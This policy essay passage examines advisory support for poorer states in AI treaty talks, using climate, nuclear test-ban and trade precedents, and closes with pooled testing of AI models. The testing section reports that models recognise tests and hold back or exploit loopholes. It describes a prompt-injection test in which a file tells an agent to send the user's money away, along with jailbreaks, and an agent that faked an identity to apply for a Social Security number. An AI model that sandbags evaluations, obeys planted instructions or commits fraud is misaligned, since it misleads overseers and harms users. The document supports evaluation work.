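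The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research group in London, works more closely with a single bloc. It has advised the LDC Group on law, science and strategy since 2011, working directly with the group's chair and core negotiators during the talks, according to IIED's *Providing on-demand legal, technical and strategic advice to the Least Developed Countries Group*. It also trains new negotiators. IIED's *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) reports that thirteen early-career negotiators took part in the 2024 sessions and took formal leadership roles on subjects such as technology and carbon markets. By advising a bloc, one team reaches more than forty governments, but its advice has to suit their common position, and a member that disagrees with the group may need its own lawyer.

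### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

Pacific leaders were calling global warming an urgent crisis before 1990, when there was no climate convention and no organisation to advise them on one. At the UN talks in Poznań in December 2008, AOSIS proposed that governments limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Most large states regarded 2°C as ambitious enough. Climate Analytics, a research organisation in Berlin, opened the same year to help small islands and LDCs use the best available science in the talks, according to its Policy Commons entry, *Climate Analytics*. From 2009 the islands campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive".

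Their next gain was procedural. In the Cancún Agreements of 2010, governments adopted the 2°C limit but promised to review it between 2013 and 2015 and to consider 1.5°C. This mattered because large states that had refused the lower limit now had to discuss the evidence for it. During the review, delegates questioned climate scientists directly over several sessions. A 2015 report included the scientists' answers and concluded that 2°C was not a safe threshold and that governments should push the limit as low as possible. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

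At the Paris summit that December, the organisers asked Saint Lucia to help facilitate the second week of talks. Its environment minister, James Fletcher, had Bill Hare of Climate Analytics as his science adviser. Fletcher and Hare recall in *Why 1.5C matters* that by then over 100 countries supported the 1.5°C limit and the French hosts backed it strongly. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

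That wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. Fletcher and Hare call the limit operational and legally binding, and say it works together with a clause on balancing greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century. But the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* judged the 1.5°C goal "almost entirely illusory" without a requirement to stop burning fossil fuels. The goal has since had more influence than that judgment suggests. Fletcher and Hare trace several later targets to it, including the European Union's plan to cut emissions by 90% by 2040. They also expect warming to pass 1.5°C by the early 2030s unless countries act urgently.

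Fletcher and Hare were participants, so their account is unlikely to understate how much of this was due to the scientists. The islands chose the 1.5°C limit for reasons of survival, and a coalition of more than 100 countries would have mattered with or without a good adviser. The science seems to have counted most during the review, when it weakened the argument that 2°C was already safe. The most thorough evidence came later, in a special report on 1.5°C that governments in Paris requested from the UN's climate science panel. According to Climate Analytics' *Small Islands and 1.5°C*, the report, finished in 2018, confirmed that small islands face disproportionately high risks.

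Climate Analytics could face the same charge of steering as IDEAS. An added complication is that its scientists both helped island delegations argue for 1.5°C and co-edited a journal issue of studies on what 1.5°C would mean for islands. Anyone who doubted the findings could fairly ask whether they would have published opposite ones. Their reply is that AOSIS had set the goal, so they were supporting a client's position rather than supplying it. Other researchers could also check the work, since the UN panel assessed the whole literature and all governments could comment on its drafts.

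AI negotiators do not yet have an equivalent of that literature, so a delegation that wants a particular capability threshold will find fewer independent studies to cite than Saint Lucia had in 2015. The islands' procedural step is easier to copy. A delegation that cannot win a strict threshold today could ask for a review on a set date, in which scientists answer delegates' questions, and for the text to name the stricter threshold as the option to consider.

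### Scientists who started before the test ban talks

Preparing evidence that rival states will accept takes much longer than hiring a lawyer, which a delegation can do in a week. The clearest example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. States would not sign such a ban unless they could detect cheating. Bombs exploded deep underground are the hardest to detect because they send out seismic waves much as earthquakes do.

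At first, other governments depended on what the nuclear powers told them. In September 1957 the United States carried out the first fully contained underground test. Its Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic stations had picked up the signal no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, because a station in Alaska had recorded the blast. A government that had believed the first figure would have concluded that nobody could monitor a test ban. Console (2025), an Italian former member of the expert group that later designed the monitoring system, tells this history in *The GSE Story*.

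At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, the superpowers considered a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which was never built. They disagreed over how many events a year it would leave unexplained. The Soviet Union estimated 20 and the United States 100. Each estimate suited the side that made it, because more unexplained events would justify more foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union wanted as few as possible.

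In 1973, after another meeting of experts, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never settle such questions. Sweden and other governments pressed for a permanent group. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts and told it to specify a monitoring system. Scientists from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru, attended at least one of its first four sessions.

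By 1978 the group had a basic design, with more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. The group then ran three worldwide tests of the design, mostly on natural earthquakes. The treaty's monitoring system still follows the 1978 design.

| Dates | Who took part | What they sent | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements from the recordings, such as arrival times | Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
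| 1991 | About as many | Measurements and some full recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995 to 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous data from primary stations, recordings on request from the others | One prototype centre near Washington |

The third test began before the treaty was finished and ran until the permanent organisation in Vienna could take over. The prototype centre catalogued 99,212 events, trained analysts from many countries and passed its software to the Vienna organisation.

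In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013), Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, explains why it worked. Governments did not treat its work as a substitute for negotiations or a promise to start them, so states that opposed a ban could still send scientists. The group reported to a political body, which encouraged governments to pay for stations and tests. It had long mandates and only two chairs in twenty years. For political reasons it had to stick to seismology, and other experts added the remaining methods later.

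This is a participant's account, but the dates support it. The nearest equivalent among the AI forums is probably the UN's scientific panel, which has no comparable mandate to build and try out a testing system.

The group depended heavily on the United States, which housed the prototype centre and had paid for NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in Norway whose staff played important roles in the group from the beginning. The Americans wanted NORSAR for watching Soviet tests. Even so, there is unusually strong evidence that its recordings were reliable. After the Cold War, researchers compared them with the two superpowers' own lists of tests, and according to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, NORSAR had recorded every test. American money could have influenced who built the system and where, but anyone could check the results against an independent record. Results from AI tests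 are harder to check this way.

### One data centre for all members

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna now runs the system, although the treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Formally, the organisation is still a preparatory commission. At the end of 2025 it had 187 member states and 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to its annual report. Besides seismic stations, the network has sensors for sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

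Suppose that a state secretly explodes a bomb underground.

1. Seismic stations in several countries record the waves and send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, almost in real time.
2. Software matches the signals from different stations and estimates where, how deep and how strong the event was.
3. Analysts check and correct the result, which goes into a bulletin for all member states.
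4. If radioactive gas leaks out, other stations may detect it later, and models of the winds help trace it to its source.
5. Each member state receives the bulletin and can also have the raw data. Its own specialists examine them and advise the government.
6. The government decides whether it believes that the event was a nuclear test.

The data centre leaves the final judgement on any event to the states (Chaari, 2025, *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification*). This protects the staff in Vienna from having to accuse a member, but a government without specialists still has to rely on somebody else's opinion of the evidence it receives.

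National data centres are supposed to fill that gap. These are small teams, often in a university or a geological institute, that analyse the system's data and advise their own authorities. The CTBTO describes that advisory role as the ultimate goal of its training. It gives the centres a free software package, NDC-in-a-Box, which includes some of the tools its own analysts use, so an analyst in Kampala can reanalyse an event from the same recordings as one in Vienna. The national team works only for its government, so its advisory role is separate from the secretariat's work.

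The CTBTO (2025) puts its total cost at about $3.1 billion, of which around 80% went to verification. Installing and upgrading the stations accounted for $558 million. Helping poorer members use the data costs far less than collecting it, but that help began much later.

### Members that cannot use the data

Members had equal access on paper, but many could not use it. Some had no working account on the CTBTO's system, and others had no national data centre or had let one lapse. In 2022 the organisation started a programme for these members, with extra money from the European Union and Monaco. The CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* directs its equipment to least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

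By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reopened accounts, 17 had set up or revived a national centre, and 19 had received computers and software. The CTBTO installed ten sets of equipment that year, four of them in LDCs (Djibouti, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen). It held 24 training events for about 560 people and paid for 16 experts, mostly from developing countries, to attend the committee where member states discuss the system.

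These numbers measure what the CTBTO provided, but it is less clear whether the new centres use the data. The CTBTO is studying how much data they download and interviewing their staff, but in 2025, almost three decades after it began work, it was still developing indicators for its training. A government that has no dispute with a nuclear power may see little reason to pay an analyst. The organisation therefore promotes other uses of the data, such as tsunami warnings, for which 22 states have signed agreements.

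Weak capacity in poorer states also affects the evidence other states receive. The treaty makes each host country pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO admits that many developing countries struggle to do so. In 2025 it had to work to stabilise stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka, while two in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operating. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help with the costs. At a conference on the treaty that September, Israel, which has not ratified it, complained that some stations in the Middle East supply no data, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Member states have nevertheless frozen the CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, so repairs and help for national centres will increasingly depend on voluntary contributions.

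## Deciding what an AI advisory body does, for whom and with whose money

The advisers in the trade, climate and test ban talks each did part of the work that a delegation needs in AI talks. Governments that want a similar body for AI have to choose which parts to combine, who may use the body and who pays for it. Several organisations already offer poorer countries help with AI, so planners should first find out what they don't cover.

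### What is already on offer

By February 2026, fourteen countries had nominated institutions for a UN-backed network of AI capacity-building centres, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). They include China, India and Brazil, but also Guinea and Trinidad and Tobago. The centres have adopted a cooperation framework, and each fills in an "offer sheet" listing what it can do for the others. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, a former member of the UN's expert group on AI, presented the network as a companion to the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It is meant to give every country enough understanding of AI to join the discussion.

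The centres' representatives talked mostly about teaching. Women in a Saudi programme take 26 hours of online classes and earn a Microsoft certificate. Kenya has trained more than 300 women in its foreign ministry this way. Some of them will probably find a meeting on AI easier to follow, but a basic course is unlikely to teach them what Microsoft could refuse to do under the Paris Call, which it signed.

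The proposed Global Fund for AI would be much larger. In July 2025 Guterres suggested starting it with $1 billion to $3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Over two to four years, the money would help the countries with the least AI capacity reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of least developed countries had none. A strategy would help a government instruct its delegates, but the Fund's results would come too late for the present talks, since Guterres wants states to agree on a framework within a year. In July 2026 the South Centre was still calling for the Fund.

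UNCTAD, which provided nearly all the outside help that developing countries had in the TRIPS talks, has come closest to proposing an advisory centre. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global AI hub to help countries adopt, adapt and develop AI. The hub would be modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical assistance and policy advice through a network of experts. Helping a ministry run a crop disease model on cheap hardware, for example, is different work from helping it respond to a draft treaty clause.

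The UN Office for South-South Cooperation promotes joint work among developing countries. In April it planned a paper and a policy discussion to prepare these countries for the Geneva Dialogue, according to its *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Both were due by the end of June, about a week before the Dialogue opened. The paper was to sketch how AI might develop in poorer countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and it was mainly about cooperation among them rather than safety.

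China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more soon joined. The 37 include Ethiopia, Mozambique and Zambia. WAICO's first priority is capacity building, and CISS (2026), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries at the time of the launch.

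WAICO also has the task of aligning its members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece. SESEC leaves open whether members will end up with Chinese standards. An adviser may have to help a member resist that. Kenya and South Africa, for example, belong to WAICO and also backed the Norwegian and Finnish call for mandatory testing before release. If WAICO's standards are weaker than that, the two governments will need advice from someone who works for neither group.

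None of these bodies or plans would give a delegation its own lawyer to read a new draft overnight. This kind of help is also missing from the wider debate about new institutions. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) sorts possible organisations by six functions, from building scientific consensus to sharing AI's benefits, and advising individual states is not among them.

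### Which jobs belong together

An advisory body could take on five jobs, which differ in the staff they need and in who should see the work.

| Job | What it takes | Who should see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining evidence | A few scientists who follow the research | Everyone |
| Drafting legal text | Treaty lawyers who can answer overnight | The client, though general explanations can go to everyone |
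| Advising on positions | Advisers who know the client's politics and have its trust | Only the client |
| Testing models on request | Engineers, computing power and access from the developer | Everyone, if the results are to persuade other delegations |
| Training | Teachers, and officials with time to attend | Everyone |

Testing AI models conflicts badly with advising states on their negotiating positions. Suppose that Kenya asks for a test in Swahili, and the office finds that a widely sold model refuses in English to explain how to sabotage a water pump but explains it in Swahili. In the same week, other staff write Kenya's brief for a clause that would make developers test in national languages. Even if the result is correct, the developer's home government can say that the office picked the questions to suit its client, and other delegations have no easy way to tell. They may also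 wonder whether the office would have published a test that found nothing wrong. The developer also has good reason not to give special access to people who draft the other side's arguments.

The office could put testers and advisers in separate units with separate heads and budgets. This would help, but outsiders would still see the same name on both documents. It could also stop claiming neutrality and present its tests as evidence from one party, as lawyers do with expert witnesses. Kenya would then have a useful argument, but the result would carry less weight with undecided governments.

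It is better for a separate organisation to do the testing. The nuclear test ban treaty similarly separates the data centre in Vienna from the national teams that advise governments. The AI advisers would help a client decide which test to request, then explain the results and their weaknesses. They would need to be as critical of the testing organisation as of a developer.

One office can probably both explain evidence and advise on positions, as Climate Analytics did for the small island states. Because AI has fewer independent studies against which to check an adviser's claims than climate change does, the office should explain evidence in signed papers that go to all clients and put its advice on tactics in a separate document.

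Training competes with the other jobs mainly for staff time. It is easy to fund because donors can count the participants, and the WTO's experience suggests that demand for it will not run out. A small office that accepted every request for a course could soon have its lawyers teaching when they were needed to follow changes in the drafts. The advisory body could leave general courses to the UN network, which already runs them, and train officials only by working with them on real texts, as the ACWL does in its secondments.

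That leaves a small office that explains evidence, drafts text and advises on positions.

### Who may ask for help

The office could serve every developing country, but that would include China, whose companies build some of the most capable AI models. The same staff might then advise both China and Barbados on one inspection clause. Limiting the service to LDCs and small island states would avoid this. Together with the landlocked developing countries, these groups comprise 92 states by the United Nations' count, and using the UN's lists would settle most disputes about eligibility. But the rule would exclude Ghana and Kenya, which are in none of these groups and have much at stake.

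A third option is to admit any state without its own AI safety institute. This targets the right weakness, but it would admit rich states that have not founded an institute and exclude Kenya, a founding member of the international network of institutes. It would also discourage governments from building capacity, since a state that set up even a three-person institute would lose its adviser.

The UN's scale of AI maturity, which runs from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", would be hard to use in deciding who gets free advice, although it looks like a neater test. It describes its levels in phrases such as minimal expertise and weak infrastructure, so governments could argue for years over where they belonged, and some would argue for the lowest level to get the free advice.

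The ACWL's arrangement, which exempts LDCs from contributions and charges other developing countries by category, seems the best one to copy. An AI body should treat small island states like LDCs, because their delegations are just as short of people, and give both groups priority for staff time. It also needs to exclude any state where a frontier developer has its headquarters, a rule the ACWL never needed. That would exclude China now and might later exclude other states, which could presumably afford their own advisers by then.

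Few least developed countries ask the Advisory Centre on WTO Law for advice, even though it is free. An AI advisory body should therefore give each of these countries a named adviser who calls the ministry before every negotiating session.

### Where to put it

A new treaty body would give clients the most control, because they would be its members and could vote on its budget. It could also ask its host country for legal protection for its archives, as international organisations usually do. But it would be slow to set up. The treaty that created the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) took more than 19 months to enter into force.

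WAICO's founders chose to start quickly. Magliveras reports that their agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. WAICO's Council can meet with two thirds of the members present and, if consensus fails, decides by two thirds of the votes cast. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras's worry that such a body would be an international organisation in name only seems justified. Founders of an advisory body should require more ratifications and find a temporary home for the staff until the agreement takes effect.

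The South Centre has offices in Geneva, experience of coordinating delegations and a legal status that governments recognise. An advisory unit there could open within months. But it would depend on the same few paying members, including China, and share the Centre's reputation for taking sides against Western governments. Kenya, Rwanda and most Pacific island states are not members, so they would have no vote on how the unit worked.

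A service attached to the UN would reach every state, and there is demand for one. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Many researchers also want the UN at the centre of AI safety, including Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

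UN staff must be neutral, so they cannot secretly advise one member against another. Washington would also probably object loudly to a UN office that wrote other countries' negotiating briefs. In the Security Council that month, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Nor does the UN have funds to spare, since it gave no new money from its regular budget even to the Dialogue (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

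Gill has called for a "networked approach" to capacity building, and Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* describes the UN's role in it as a "supportive facilitator". That role would suit the UN well here. Its staff could explain procedure, keep a roster of outside experts and pay for travel, while advice on positions would come from outside the UN.

Regional centres would know their clients better, work in their languages and face fewer conflicts where the region already has a common position. Camelli and de Mooij also propose regional hubs, though mainly to share computing power and skills. But Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific would each need a treaty lawyer and a specialist in AI testing, and there may not be enough good ones. The largest state in a region might also dominate its centre. One office in Geneva with a few advisers posted to regional organisations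 would provide most of the benefit for less money.

A non-profit organisation is the quickest legal form to set up and the easiest to close if it fails. LRI and the IDEAS Centre both show how much a small one can do. A non-profit can let client governments elect most of its board, so that donors do not control the spending as they did at IDEAS. But its files are harder to protect legally than those of a treaty body.

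The most practical plan is probably to start as a non-profit of that kind and begin negotiating a treaty at the same time. The Commonwealth adviser began with one person and a six-month trial. Several years of good advice would make it easier to win support for the treaty.

### What each kind of money does

If the office has fifteen staff at $250,000 each a year, including rent and travel, it would cost $3.75 million a year. That is somewhat below the $5 million to $50 million that Curl estimates for the cheapest type of AI organisation. Ten years of the office would cost less than 4% of the smallest sum that Guterres suggested for the Global Fund.

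An endowment protects independence best, because donors cannot take the money back when they dislike the advice. At a 4% return, an endowment of about $94 million would cover the whole budget. Few governments will give that much to a body that has not yet given any advice, so the endowment will have to grow over time.

Client fees make the staff accountable to the states they advise, but they raise little. If a hundred governments owed $10,000 each and paid as reliably as the South Centre's members do, the office would receive less than $200,000 a year, about 5% of its costs. The states that benefit most from an advisory body are the least able to pay, so it would be a mistake to follow Curl's recommendation and charge members according to how much they benefit, as the International Maritime Organization does by basing dues on the size of a country's merchant fleet. WAICO's agreement bases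 dues on the Universal Postal Union's ten contribution classes, plus an extra one for the least developed members. An advisory body could use that scale for its paying clients and avoid months of haggling.

Yearly government grants are easier to get, but governments can more easily withdraw them. More than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and Curl reports that some observers blamed its slow declaration of the COVID-19 emergency on fear of losing China's funding. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if all voluntary contributions stopped. An advisory body without an endowment cannot meet that standard at first, but it can ask for five-year pledges instead of yearly ones and keep a year's costs in reserve.

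Philanthropic foundations can decide faster than governments and have no companies to protect in the talks, but they often have firm opinions about AI. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risks might object at grant renewal if most clients wanted advice on the price of computing power. Some foundations may also hold shares in AI companies, which the office should ask about before accepting a grant.

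Money from AI companies is the most dangerous kind, even in the indirect forms that the United Nations has suggested for the Global Fund. Under one proposal, large technology platforms would voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, so $2 trillion of transactions would yield $1 billion at the higher rate. A fixed formula gives the companies less influence than a grant that they negotiate each year, but they could stop paying at any time. Under another proposal, companies would provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets. That may be a fair bargain for a school system, but it is a poor one for a government that is about to negotiate the company's obligations.

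Curl also suggests that a body enforcing AI standards could charge for audits. About 45 companies paying around $200,000 each would bring in some $9 million a year, more than twice what the advisory office needs. But an adviser that relied on such fees would, like WIPO, get most of its income from the companies whose interests its clients are trying to limit. WAICO may take money from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. The Council has to judge each gift, so a flat ban is simpler to enforce.

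A workable start would be five governments pledging $750,000 a year each for five years, with anything extra going into an endowment.

### Rules for the founding text

Some of these arrangements belong in the founding text, where a new director or an annoyed donor cannot easily change them. The first group covers the board and the money:

1. Client governments elect five of the nine board members, including at least two from LDCs and one from a small island state. Donors choose two. Those seven appoint a treaty lawyer and a specialist in AI testing.
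2. Nobody may sit on the board while representing a government in talks on AI, although the ACWL has allowed the equivalent.
3. The board sets the budget and the priorities and can dismiss the director. It never sees a client's question or the answer.
4. No donor may provide more than 20% of the core budget in any year, so at least five must contribute.
5. AI developers and their main investors may not contribute money, staff or free services. Access to a model for testing is a different matter, and the terms should be public.
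6. Donors may restrict a grant to a broad purpose, such as travel for LDC delegates, but not to a particular clause or position.

Rules 4 and 6 follow proposals by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, which Curl recommends for AI organisations in general. Her third proposal, a minimum number of donors for each project, would also make sense for any work outside the core budget.

Conflicts between clients will be more common than at the ACWL, because a dispute there usually has two sides, while sixty clients in one negotiation may disagree about dozens of clauses. For example, Barbados might want a clause that lets regulators withdraw a dangerous model, while Rwanda opposes it because local firms build on downloaded models. The ACWL's practice of helping whoever asks first therefore needs some adjustment.

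1. Both governments receive the same written explanation of what the clause would do.
2. Barbados asks first for advice on its position and gets a staff adviser.
3. Rwanda gets an adviser from an outside roster and, unlike at the ACWL, neither side pays extra.
4. The two advisers keep separate files, and neither can open the other's.
5. A conflicts officer, who advises nobody, records which adviser works for whom on which clause.

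The office should tell every client when they join that it may be advising others on the same text. If it told clients only when a conflict arose, they would learn that another client had asked for advice. Where a bloc has a common position, its chair can be the client, but each member should keep the right to ask for its own adviser.

The confidentiality clause should cover the client's name as well as the question and the advice, and it should continue to bind staff after they leave. The office should not share this information with donors, the host government or the testing partner. Only the client may release the advice. Statistics can also reveal confidential information, so the office should publish the number of requests on a subject only when at least five governments have asked about it. Staff should keep client files off AI systems run by the companies under discussion, because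 anything they enter into a commercial chatbot, such as a draft fallback position, goes to the developer's servers.

Everything else should be public as far as possible. After each negotiating session, the office should publish its explanations of the clauses without naming anyone, as LRI does with its opinions. It should publish its accounts and grant agreements every year. The testing partner should announce the publication date before it runs a test, so that nobody can suppress an awkward result. Developers should have ten working days to point out errors or details that would help an attacker, but no veto over publication.

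The founding text should also require the office to return each government's files and destroy its own copies before it closes, so that clients know what will happen to their secrets if the money runs out.

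## Testing AI models on behalf of many states

The testing organisation that works beside the advisory body would carry out pooled evaluation, in which one team tests models for many states that split the cost and share the results. Companies currently run many of the safety assessments of their own models, according to UN News (2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in July that the companies also largely design the assessment methods. Independent assessors check medicines and aircraft, but assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

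A delegation cannot tell whether a company's own tests are thorough, or ask for a test that the company skipped. The tests may still be good, since the people who built a model know it best. The panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a pooled team might attract clients well beyond the poorest states.

### What a test can measure

A test of dangerous ability measures what a model could do if misused, for example by having it try to break into a copy of a bank's network. A test of safeguards measures how hard it is to make the model help with something its developer meant to block. A language test measures whether the model behaves as well in Hausa as in English, and whether its safeguards suit local conditions. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that might use mobile money platforms and a local language. A filter built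 around American credit cards could miss it.

Negotiators need to know whether a test result reflects a model's abilities or its safeguards. A model that refuses every request to write malicious software may still be very good at writing it, and somebody may find a way round the refusal. A capability threshold therefore depends on tests of dangerous ability, while a clause on release conditions depends more on safeguards.

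The tests also require different levels of access to the model. The deepest is access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that a tester needs in order to run a copy.

| Access | What the team can do | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | See what an ordinary user sees, in any language | What the model could do if it did not refuse |
| A version without safeguards | Measure ability that refusals would hide | How the version on sale behaves |
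| The weights | Run the model on its own machines, retrain it, study its inner workings and repeat the test years later | How well the filters on the developer's own servers work |

Evaluators can run language tests and many tests of safeguards through a model's public interface. Tests of dangerous ability usually need more access, such as a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply unless it has published the weights. Researchers can also train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The panel points out that outsiders can do this with a closed model, whose weights are secret, only if the developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

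### From a negotiator's question to a result

Bangladesh might have to decide whether to back a clause requiring safeguards to work equally well in every language in which a company sells its model. Its minister might ask whether the models on sale are safe in Bengali. The team would then take six steps.

1. Turn the question into something countable. The testers and Bangladesh's adviser narrow "safe" to how often each model refuses to help with fraud in Bengali and in English. The delegation decides beforehand what result would change its position. A gap of 20 points might justify fighting for the clause, and a gap of 2 points would not.
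2. Get access. The public interface will do here. The team records the exact version and date, and asks the company for written permission to probe the safeguards, because a company that notices strange prompts may close the account.
3. Draw out the model's full ability. In a hacking test, this means giving the model tools, time, expert instructions and many attempts. In the fraud test, it means including the false excuses and disguised requests that a determined fraudster would use.
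4. Score the answers. Native speakers grade them by written rules, without knowing which model produced which answer. The rules have to cover polite evasions as well as a flat no.
5. State the uncertainty. The team gives a margin of error and lists what the margin leaves out, such as clumsy translations or graders who disagree.
6. Report in plain words. For example: "Out of 385 requests for help with fraud, the model refused 327 in English and 270 in Bengali. The gap is about 15 points, and very probably between 9 and 21." A delegate can read that aloud in a meeting. The method goes in an annex.

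The team should mix harmless requests, such as how to report a scam, into the fraud test. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Getting a model to show its full ability is the step most likely to mislead a delegation, because a model that recognises a test may hold back. *The International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests, and that they also exploit loopholes in them. A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into the copied bank has shown that it can, but if it fails, the team should write that it failed in ten attempts with these tools, not that it can't break in.

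### What the joint tests found

The closest thing to pooled evaluation so far is a series of joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

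Two of the tests covered several languages. The first tested chat models. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this test, which dates from February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The other tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or bank transfers to complete tasks. The network published those results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

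| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of acceptable results, better and worse model | 85.1% and 73.7% | 46% and 23% |
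| How often AI graders disagreed with human graders | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

Singapore's institute ran both tests on its own software, and the other institutes mainly translated prompts and graded answers in the languages they knew. This division of labour would suit a pooled team, because Kenya could translate and grade in Swahili without owning a data centre.

In the chat test, safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but no language was more than about 10 to 15 points behind. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At least one model handled only about half of these acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Both models protected private information better in some other languages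 than in English, so a delegation could be wrong to assume that its own language always fares worse.

The graders' problems are more useful to a new testing team than the scores:

- The AI grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The AI grader passed the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader judged that it encouraged the act.
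- In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models avoided direct refusals, which would seem impolite.
- The Cantonese graders worked in Canada, where copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt meant to tempt the model into infringing that copyright therefore tested nothing.
- One Telugu question about a man in Yokohama produced a reply that drifted into English and the birthplace of the actor Reese Witherspoon.

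The agent test measured fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks a user asked for something criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own, including phishing and impersonation.

The low scores in the agent test reflect both unsafe behaviour and failure to complete ordinary tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as failing if it could not complete a harmless task, which happened in around 30% of such tasks in English. The teams also had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools. If they translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety. With 156 tasks per language, the margin of error is about 8 points, so most differences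 between languages are too small to rely on. Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

Some agents noticed that the tools were fake. This happened at least seven times in English. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to do such simulations responsibly.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office also ran hacking tests on two openly available models, with ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. For roughly half of the 79 easier tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so testing each task only once would have underestimated both models. Five attempts were about as informative as ten. Doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool made a significant difference. The choice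 of tasks mattered most. Both models were much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, which may well benefit more from being allowed to process more text.

### What a test costs

The fraud test shows how many prompts a team needs. To estimate a refusal rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, statisticians use this formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of prompts, p is the refusal rate and e is the margin of error. The team does not know p in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest n.

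1. With p at 0.5 and e at 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 384.2. The team rounds up to 385 prompts.
2. Five languages (say English, Bengali, Hausa, Nepali and Swahili) and three models make 15 combinations, or 5,775 answers.
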